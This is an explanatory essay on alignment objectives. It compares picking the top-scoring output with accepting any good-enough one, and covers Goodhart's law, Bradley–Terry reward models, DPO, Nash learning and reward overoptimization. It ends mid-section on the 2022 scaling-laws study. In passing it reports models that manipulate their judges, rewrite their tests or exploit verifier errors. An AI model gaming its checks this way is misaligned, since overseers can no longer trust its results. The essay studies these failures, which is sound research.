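# Is alignment a contest between outputs or a search for an acceptable one?

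## Two kinds of objective: the best output and an acceptable output

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, much of that effort consists of selecting among the many answers a model can give to the same request. Developers have a person, another model or test code judge the answers, then use the judgments either to choose an answer to that request or to train the model to give answers like those judged favorably. The selection can aim for the best output, meaning the one judged better than the others, or for any output that is good enough.

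Judgments of outputs contain errors, so a hard search for the highest score also finds the outputs whose scores are most inflated. If the judgments were perfect, there would be little reason to accept a good-enough output instead of the best one, except to save the effort of searching further.

### Ten answers to one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool sweater, and the model drafts ten answers. A reward model, trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs, rates each draft from 0 to 10. That score is the proxy reward. The true reward is how good the answer is by the designer's standards, which here means the rating a careful textile expert would give it after trying the advice.

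| Answer | Content | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pour salt on it and wait | 5.8 | 4 |
| B | One line: blot with cold water | 5.2 | 6 |
| C | Two paragraphs on the history of wine stains, then some sound advice | 7.1 | 5 |
| D | Hot machine wash | 3.9 | 1 |
| E | Blot, rinse cold, use wool detergent, dry flat | 7.4 | 9 |
| F | Ten-step guide with headings; step six is chlorine bleach | 9.6 | 0 |
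| G | Blot, dab with diluted vinegar, use wool detergent | 7.9 | 8 |
| H | Take it to a dry cleaner | 4.9 | 6 |
| I | A question about the care label and no advice | 3.1 | 3 |
| J | Blot, rinse cold, use wool detergent, nothing about drying | 6.8 | 8 |

"Take the winner" selects F, which is long, tidy and confident. Following it would destroy the sweater, because chlorine bleach dissolves wool. This failure is plausible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists authoritative tone and formatting among the shallow features that earned human approval in training and that optimization then exploits.

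If the acceptance threshold, the score at which an answer counts as good enough, is 6.5, then C, E, F, G and J pass. A random pick from those five has an average true reward of 6.0, compared with 5.0 for a random pick from all ten, and a one-in-five chance of being the bleach answer. A quantilizer, an agent that samples at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, would draw from the same five if the fraction were one half. A reader who goes down the list and stops at the first answer that passes gets C, which is dull and harmless.

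The threshold's advantage disappears in two cases. If the threshold is raised to 8, F is the only answer left, so the two rules select the same answer. If F is removed from the list, the winner is G, with a true reward of 8, while a random passing answer averages 7.5. Taking the winner is the better rule whenever the top of the ranking is reliable, so the case for a threshold depends on suspecting that it isn't.

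### Policies, pressure and distance

In machine learning, the chatbot is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given situation. The base policy, which some papers call the reference policy, is the policy before optimization. People usually treat its ordinary behavior as mostly harmless.

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection favors a high proxy reward. Keeping the best of a hundred drafts applies more of it than keeping the best of two. A common yardstick is the KL divergence, an average measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

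KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y and the natural logarithm makes the unit a "nat".

Suppose the base policy recommends bleach in 10% of its answers and something else in the other 90%. If optimization raises the bleach share to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. If the new policy always recommends bleach, the divergence is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. But if the bleach share doubles to 20%, the divergence is only 0.04 nats. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay small while a bad output becomes twice as likely, or ten times as likely if the output was rare enough to begin with, which is a weakness of the measure.

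Standard training from human feedback penalizes a policy for its distance from a reference policy. In Wang and colleagues' description, training maximizes the policy's average proxy reward minus a constant times its KL divergence from the reference policy. This penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it contains no information about which directions are bad.

### Goodhart's law

The trouble with F is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes." The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

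*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Some of the examples here come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for the proxy's errors, so a basketball team drafted on height alone will play worse than its height suggests.
- Extremal: very high proxy values occur in unusual conditions where the old link to the goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
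- Causal: pushing up the proxy leaves the goal where it was, because the correlation between them did not run from proxy to goal, and so carrying an umbrella does not bring rain.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own manipulates the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The sweater table contains the milder kinds. G scores half a point higher than E but is slightly worse, which is regressional error. C resembles a causal case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model learns length as a feature, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.

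Whether to choose the highest-scoring output or stop at an acceptable one depends on the form of the error. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as a proxy M equal to the true goal G plus random noise. If G and the noise are independent bell curves with the same spread, both centered on zero, an output with M = 4 has an expected G of 2, because on average half of the score is noise. An output with M = 5 has an expected G of 2.5, so someone who faced only this kind of error should still choose the highest score, but expect G to be lower than the score suggests. Stopping early is useful against the other three forms, where more of the proxy can mean less of the goal.

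A threshold is still vulnerable to Goodhart's law, however. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own model, a regulator picks a cutoff c and permits every state in which M is at least c. Nothing is maximized, but the cutoff alone creates enough selection pressure for the regressional and extremal forms to appear. F, for example, easily passes a threshold of 6.5.

Demski and Garrabrant add that as optimization power grows, the effects tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Good results under weak optimization are therefore poor evidence about strong optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, so its experiments were not expected to capture adversarial effects. Four years later, the survey by Wang and colleagues includes categories for models that manipulate their judges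 and models that rewrite their tests.

### Simon and the word "satisficing"

Aiming for good enough, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing," is older than AI alignment as a field. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options well and can calculate which ranks highest on his scale of preferences. His 1956 paper argued that living things adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimize. His 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described satisficing as a search with an aspiration level. The decision maker has some idea of how good an option he ought to find, and he takes the first one that meets it. Simon borrowed aspiration levels from the psychologist Kurt Lewin and others, whose work showed that these levels rise when good options are plentiful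 and fall when good options are scarce.

Simon based his account of satisficing on the limited knowledge and computing power of people and firms. The alignment case for satisficing needs a different basis, because a capable system may be able to find the highest-scoring output, and the worry is that this output might be bad. But one distinction from Simon's lecture still applies. He thought a decision maker could satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Picking the output that a reward model scores highest is the first of these, with the reward model as the simplified world.

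### How outputs are judged, and what happens next

Arguments about contests and thresholds often treat two questions as one. The first is whether outputs are judged against each other or against a standard. The second is whether the system takes the highest-scoring option or stops at one that passes. Either answer to the first question can be combined with either answer to the second.

| | Take the highest | Stop at one that passes |
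|---|---|---|
| Judged against each other | Hold a knockout between ten drafts and send the champion | Send any draft that beats a reference answer |
| Judged against a standard | Train the model to pass a test as often as possible | Send the first draft that passes the test |

The top-left cell is a version of best-of-N, drawing N outputs from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, drew eight candidate solutions to each problem and ran a single-elimination tournament of seven matches. A panel of models voted on each match, with each panelist comparing the two candidates on one aspect, such as logical soundness. They also had the same panelists approve or reject each candidate separately and took the one with the most approvals. The tournament did better in all 15 pairings of model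 and task. With GPT-5.2 on competition mathematics, it was right on 39.8% of problems, compared with 36.6% for approval voting.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), by contrast, a grader that scored each proof separately picked better proofs than either a knockout tournament or a full round of pairwise comparisons. So neither way of judging is better in general, and much depends on the quality of the judge. All of these methods select the top candidate, so the results don't show whether doing so is wise.

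The right-hand column also has working examples. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that, for attributes such as harmlessness, a response need only clear a reward threshold, on the hypothesis that people are often satisfied with anything above it. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) built a system that generates answers one at a time and determines when to stop. Its "good enough" variant estimates a benchmark reward, the 99th percentile of the rewards for the model's own answers to the prompt. It then estimates the chance that a user would prefer the best answer so far to a benchmark answer, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which that chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The "acceptance rate" is twice this chance, capped at 1, and generation stops when the rate reaches a target. A target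 of 0.9 means a 45% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward about 0.2 below the benchmark.

For acceptance rates of 0.75 and up, this took 15–35% fewer drafts than best-of-N needed for the same quality. That is a useful saving in computation, but it adds little restraint, because a draft close to the 99th percentile is roughly what best-of-100 would deliver. The main algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues is even further from Simon's idea. It aims to stop when the expected gain from one more draft no longer covers the cost of generating it, so it maximizes reward minus cost. In his lecture, Simon complained of a similar move by the economist George Stigler, who he said had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization."

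The two rows are also closer than they look when the opponent is fixed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output beats a reference answer with probability of at least one half exactly when it scores at least as high as that answer, so the reference acts as a fixed standard. The rows really differ when the opponents are other candidates that improve as the policy does, because the score needed to win then rises with every round of training.

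In the bottom-left cell, each output only has to pass a test, but training maximizes how often outputs pass. This cell is the easiest to misread because a pass/fail test resembles a "good enough" standard. Many developers now train models on such tests, using a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write down what this training maximizes. Each response earns 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not, so the average reward is the probability of acceptance. That probability is the sum of the probability of a correct response and the probability of a wrong response that the checker accepts. Because training maximizes only the sum, it can favor a policy that is correct less often. For example, one policy might pass 60% of the time and be right whenever it passes, while another passes 90% of the time, with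 50 points from correct answers and 40 from accepted errors. The second earns the higher reward despite giving fewer correct answers. Training can therefore push toward accepted errors, just as a contest can push toward F.

In the sweater example with a threshold of 6.5, a policy that always gives answer E and a policy that always gives answer F both pass every time, so the objective does not favor E. Sending the first passing draft from an unchanged base policy is a different procedure that uses the same test. If the base policy produces the ten answers equally often, this procedure gives the user the bleach answer one time in five, however long the system runs.

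## How comparisons between outputs become a training objective

A program can check a mathematical answer but not advice about a wool sweater, so developers usually collect comparisons for requests like the latter. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a model trains on an objective built from many thousands of these picks.

### From a labeled pair to a trained policy

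Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma." Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The resulting one-bit label records which answer won, but not by how much or whether the rater thought either answer was good.

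To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y has a hidden score r(y), and the chance that y beats another answer y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. The reward model that assigns these scores is often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. Each pair pushes its score gap in the winner's favor with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of the actual winner. That strength is 0.05 when the winner is already 3 points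 ahead and 0.73 when it is 1 point behind, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the strongest effect on training.

The policy then trains for a high average score under the usual KL penalty, whose weight is β. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

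Suppose the base policy gives the ten sweater answers equally often and their proxy rewards are Bradley–Terry scores. The bleach answer F scores 2.2 higher than the best answer E, so raters would pick F over E 90% of the time. With β = 5, F's share of the policy's answers rises from 10% to about 19%, and the average true reward stays at about 5.0. With β = 1, F's share is 67% and the average true reward is 2.4. As β approaches zero, F's share approaches 100%.

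Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z. The Z terms cancel when two answers to the same request are compared, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the labeled pairs. The score remains implicit in the ratio of new to old probability.

The Bradley–Terry assumption requires more than a consistent ranking of answers. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C (not those in the sweater table). If A beats B with probability 0.6, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds are about 2.33. Under the model these odds multiply, so A must beat C with odds of 3.5, or a probability of about 0.778. Real raters might prefer A to C only 65% of the time.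 They would still rank A above B and B above C, but no set of scores would reproduce all three probabilities, so the fitted reward model could only approximate them.

### What justifies win rate

Zhang and Ranganath also asked which ways of evaluating a model rest on pairwise data alone. They set two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which a policy and its rival each give one fixed answer to a single request. The policy's evaluation must then rise with the probability that raters prefer its answer. The second, prevalence-consistency, covers mixtures. If a policy acts like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its evaluation must be 0.3 times the first model's plus 0.7 times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of requests and rivals.

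Only one family of measures meets both conditions. Because any policy is a mixture of single answers, prevalence-consistency lets the evaluation be split into individual matchups, and preference-consistency ties the value of each matchup to the probability of winning it. Each measure in the family is therefore the average of h(P(y beats y′)) over prompts, the policy's answers y and the rival's answers y′, where h can be any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the measure is the ordinary win rate, which is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's answer to the rival's on the same prompt.

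The choice of h can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy X wins 99% of comparisons on half of the requests and 30% on the other half, while policy Y wins 70% on all of them. Y has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 64.5%. But if h converts probabilities to log-odds, X has the higher average, 1.87 against 0.85. Zhang and Ranganath prove that every h and every rival lead to the same best policy when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. When it doesn't, the best policy can depend on h and the rival, so an instruction to maximize the win rate has to specify both.

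The theorem is also narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Everything should be understood through win rate*, because it takes comparisons as the only data. A safety test, or a rater's remark that both answers are useless, is information from outside the comparisons, and no one has to accept a rule against using it. Prevalence-consistency also has a drawback, which is that rare disasters barely lower a policy's score. If a policy that wins 70% of its comparisons starts giving the bleach answer to one request in a hundred, and loses all of those comparisons, its win rate only falls to 69.3%. An h that drops steeply near zero would penalize this more, but the comparisons don't determine h.

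In practice, maximizing win rate directly works less well than the theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public sets of prompts. A separate "oracle" model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so the true preferences were known exactly. They tried three versions of h, four strengths of the KL penalty and three sources of preference estimates, including the oracle itself. No version of h was best throughout, and more accurate preference estimates often didn't help. In one setting with the log-odds objective and the weakest penalty, a policy trained on a learned reward model beat its starting point 70% of the time. The policy trained on the oracle won only 42% of the time, so it was worse than its starting point even though the oracle was also the judge.

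A run's success at minimizing its own training loss predicted its win rate better than any of these choices did. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that the difficulty is in the optimization, and that this can cancel the theoretical advantage. By their theory, standard reward-model training should beat DPO, which should beat simply imitating the preferred answers, but the order for ease of optimization is the reverse. The experiments used one small model and one optimization algorithm, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

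### The missing zero point

Subtracting 20 from every proxy reward in the sweater table lowers F to −10.4 and E to −12.6. The gap between them is still 2.2, and every predicted comparison stays the same. The trained policy doesn't change either, because dividing by Z cancels the constant. The constant can also differ between requests, so a reward of 7 for sweater advice and a reward of 7 for tax advice need not mean similar quality.

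Comparisons between answers to the same request don't show whether the winner is acceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model on fresh comparisons and on the behavior it produces, and should not read its raw score as an absolute value. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and doubts that comparisons alone imply a true numerical reward rather than just an ordering.

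This makes an acceptance threshold hard to set. The threshold of 6.5 in the sweater example made sense because the scores ran from 0 to 10 and were supposed to mean something. For a reward model trained only on comparisons, 6.5 is an arbitrary cutoff. The stopping rule of Kalayci and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each draft with the 99th percentile of the language model's own answers. But that standard is also relative, so an answer at the 99th percentile will still be bad if nearly all of the model's answers to a request are bad.

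To fix a zero point, developers need data that tie at least one answer per request to an absolute level. A rater could mark an answer as acceptable or unacceptable, or compare it with a reference answer that someone has already judged to be just good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose a small change to the comparison itself, which is to let the rater reject every answer on offer. They give this "outside option" a score of 0, so the chance of choosing answer y becomes

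exp(R(y)) / (1 + Σ exp(R(yⱼ))),

where the sum runs over the answers on offer. R(y) is then the log-odds of choosing y over rejecting everything, and a positive R means that the answer is acceptable. An invented example with 100 raters per request shows the difference.

| | Choose first answer | Choose second answer | Reject both | R of first | R of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
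| Request 2 | 10 | 6 | 84 | −2.13 | −2.64 |

For each request, 62.5% of the raters who choose an answer prefer the first, so ordinary comparison data would look the same for both. Only the rejections show that both answers to the second request are bad. Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, and that its makers used the label only to remove those pairs.

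Rho and Lee's experiment was small and synthetic. A model with 270 million parameters continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier with random noise added stood in for the human raters. On 1,000 test prompts, the reward model wrongly scored 104 bad texts as acceptable with a single draft and 210 with best-of-32, even though the average true reward rose. Rho and Lee then split the 32 drafts into two batches, allowed an early stop after the first, and raised the threshold as the number of drafts grew. This cut the errors to 63 and lowered the average true reward only from 0.486 to 0.466. A fixed threshold at zero was not enough because it let more bad texts through as the search went on.

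The zero is also only as reliable as the raters' standards. If most of them would accept the bleach answer because of its neat headings, the answer gets a positive score.

### Preference cycles and Nash learning

A reward model scores all answers on a single scale, but a group's preferences don't always fit on one. Suppose a question has a brief answer, a friendly one and a thorough one. A third of raters rank them brief, friendly, thorough. Another third rank them friendly, thorough, brief, and the rest thorough, brief, friendly. Two thirds of raters then prefer brief to friendly, two thirds friendly to thorough, and two thirds thorough to brief. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

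In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, ties aside, scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. In their simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide opinion over three answers produced a cycle. They also prove, for a standard model of how people rank things, that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. A single cycle among thousands of answers is enough to count, even if it involves only answers that nobody would choose, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Raheja and Pochhi point out that cycles can also arise when different qualities of an answer decide different comparisons.

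Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without scores. They train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the chance that the first one wins. Then they look for the policy whose worst matchup is as good as possible:

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This treats training as a game between two policies, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by switching. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. In the example above, a policy that always gives the brief answer loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives the thorough answer. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons on average against any rival, because whichever answer the rival gives ties with itself, beats one of the other two answers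 two thirds of the time and beats the remaining one a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle with three groups of raters, which make up roughly 31%, 34% and 34% of the total. One answer gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the other two, so a policy that fully maximizes the score gives only that answer, even though raters would pick one of the other two over it about 66% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 31% of the time. If the smallest group becomes slightly larger than the others, the score-maximizing policy switches entirely to a different answer, while the equilibrium policy's percentages shift by a few points.

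Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is a mixture only when no answer beats all the others by a majority. In one of their examples, an answer beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, and the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time. So Nash learning protects minority preferences when majority preferences form a cycle, but not when one answer has a bare majority over each of the others, unless a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Nash learning also has no absolute standard for an acceptable answer. If all three answers in the cycle are useless, the equilibrium policy still gives each of them a third of the time.

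Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption also makes the optimization harder. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers must solve a problem that involves both maximizing and minimizing, whereas ordinary training involves only one. Most practical methods use self-play, in which the policy competes against a copy of itself. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the current policy and the initial one as the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes how this blend can range from a fixed opponent to pure self-play. The closer it is to self-play, the faster the opponent improves as the policy does.

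*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* has the policy play itself using updates from the theory of no-regret learning, in which a player does about as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) sets each answer's reward to its win rate against the current policy's own answers. In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation of DNO's practical version, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the policy drafts several answers, an AI annotator rates them along with an answer from a stronger "teacher" model, and the policy trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ widely. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

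That is a large gain, but it isn't strong evidence for the game theory. The annotator gives each answer a single rating, so the training pairs can't contain a cycle. The convergence proof applies to an average of the policies from all rounds, but the practical method keeps a single policy. In a separate set of runs, removing the teacher's answers, removing the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, or keeping only the pairs that the teacher's answer won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge.

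*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same two-player game to diffusion models, which many image generators use. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard iterative approach can explore too little. In the worst case, its inefficiency can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The paper's algorithm adds deliberate exploration, which removes the exponential growth.

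### Do people compare better than they rate?

Comparisons are attractive because nobody has to define a good answer in advance, and because many believe that people compare more consistently than they rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a rater may be unsure whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even trained people use rating scales differently, and that one person's scale can shift from day to day.

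Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the belief with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the two groups' error rates.

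| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
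| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate every time. But taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" on those tasks only means disagreement between participants. These two tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's answers, and comparing had only a small advantage on them. A comparison also yields only one bit, while a number can carry more. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where they are sufficiently less noisy, and suggest first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

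*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) helps explain where the advantage comes from. The same professional translators judged machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and picking the better of two without marking errors. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was only slightly higher for picking than for marking one at a time, at 0.238 against 0.218 for Chinese to English and 0.240 against 0.235 for English to German. Agreement was highest for marking errors side by side, at 0.251 for Chinese to English and 0.359 for English to German.

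Seeing two outputs together seems to help raters more than giving a relative verdict does. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, annotators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. Developers could show raters two outputs together and still have them score each one against a fixed standard.

Figures from other studies are hard to compare because the tasks differ. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an α of 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. They agreed well when both chose one. For absolute scores, *M-GATE* (2026) reports that any two of its three human raters gave exactly the same score 46% to 53% of the time, with correlations of about 0.7. But in *When Consistency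 Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine annotators had an average correlation of 0.967. That is unusually high and calls for some caution, but it is evidence against the idea that absolute ratings are always unreliable.

Greater agreement between raters reduces regressional Goodhart error, which comes from noise, but it doesn't correct mistakes the raters share. If 90% of them prefer the bleach answer, making raters more consistent makes that answer win more reliably.

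The feedback format can also change what people value. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same answers. The two conflicted in 58% of human judgments, counting a tie in one and a choice in the other as a conflict. Raters tended to rate denser answers higher but to favor accuracy when comparing answers directly. Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on AI-generated ratings and another on AI-generated comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several drafts. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system's win rate was 11.2 points above the base model's, and the rating-trained system's was 5.3 points above. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained system led the base model by 4 points and the rating-trained system led it by 5.

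## What happens when a model is optimized hard against an imperfect score

A reward model trained on raters' feedback makes errors whether the raters compare answers or score them, and selecting high-scoring outputs favors those whose scores are inflated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

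### Disappointment without decline

Suppose the true reward of each draft follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution, so the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, so the winner of best-of-100 has an expected proxy reward of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. On average, half of that is error, which leaves an expected true reward of about 1.77.

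A developer who believed the score would be disappointed, but the selection still helped. A random draft has an expected true reward of 0, and fewer than one draft in 25 reaches 1.77. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule for normal rewards and errors. An output's expected true reward, measured from the average, is its proxy reward multiplied by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

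If the errors had three times the variance of the true rewards, the user would get a quarter of the gain shown by the score instead of half. This fraction is always positive, so regressional error can't make the true reward fall, however many drafts the system generates.

### How far best-of-N moves a policy

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the base policy is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive this, rank everything the base policy might write by proxy reward, and let u be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. For the winner of N drafts to land at u, the other N − 1 must all land below it, so the winner's position has probability density N · u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is the formula above. Multiplying the number of drafts by ten adds only about 2.3 nats of pressure.

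The formula assumes that no two outputs share a score. In the sweater example, the base policy has only ten equally likely answers, so a policy that always gives the bleach answer is 2.30 nats from it, but the formula gives 3.62 nats for best-of-100. Ties matter less for a real language model because it can write so many different answers.

### What makes the true reward fall

The table below continues the example with normal rewards and errors. The last column adds a rare reward-model fault that gives one draft in a thousand a score of 20 regardless of its quality.

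| Drafts | KL in nats | Proxy reward, no fault | True reward, no fault | True reward with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault rarely appears among ten drafts, so it hardly matters there, but it nearly always appears among 10,000, and a faulty draft then scores highest. The true reward peaks at a little over 100 drafts and then falls back to its starting value. If the faulty drafts were also bad ones, like the bleach answer, the true reward would end far below zero.

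Hard optimization can favor outputs with large errors even when the score has no particular fault. This happens if the error has a heavier tail than the true reward, meaning that large errors are more common than large true rewards. For example, if the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 10 about 10¹⁶ times less often than it exceeds 5. If the error follows a power law, it might become only four times rarer each time its size doubles. An output with a proxy reward of 10 then almost certainly has a large error and an ordinary true reward.

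*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarizes mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi on optimizing an imperfect proxy for a goal. More optimization remains useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers falls to zero. In the worst cases, the correlation turns negative and the goal itself declines, sometimes without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. The correlation can also be misleading. In the example with normally distributed rewards and errors, it approaches zero among the top scorers even though the average true reward keeps rising.

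Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't inspect its tail or find the turning point in advance, and the paper concludes that optimization needs a principled limit. Nobody can read the turning point off the proxy alone, but developers can have careful judges check a sample of highly optimized outputs, which would at least reveal a decline that has already begun.

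The true reward doesn't always decline, either. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They drew a true reward at random, built proxies at various distances from it, and optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell. That share depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

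Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. The possible policies form a solid with many corners, and at least one corner is optimal for any given reward. A proxy close to the true reward has the same best corner, but if the proxy differs enough, its best corner is a different one, and the policy may lose true reward on its way there.

The extremal form of Goodhart's law is a likely cause of decline in language models. Best-of-10,000 picks an answer that scores in about the top 0.01%, and the training data may contain nothing similar.

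### The 2022 curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, measured the decline. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, and used the gold score as the true reward.
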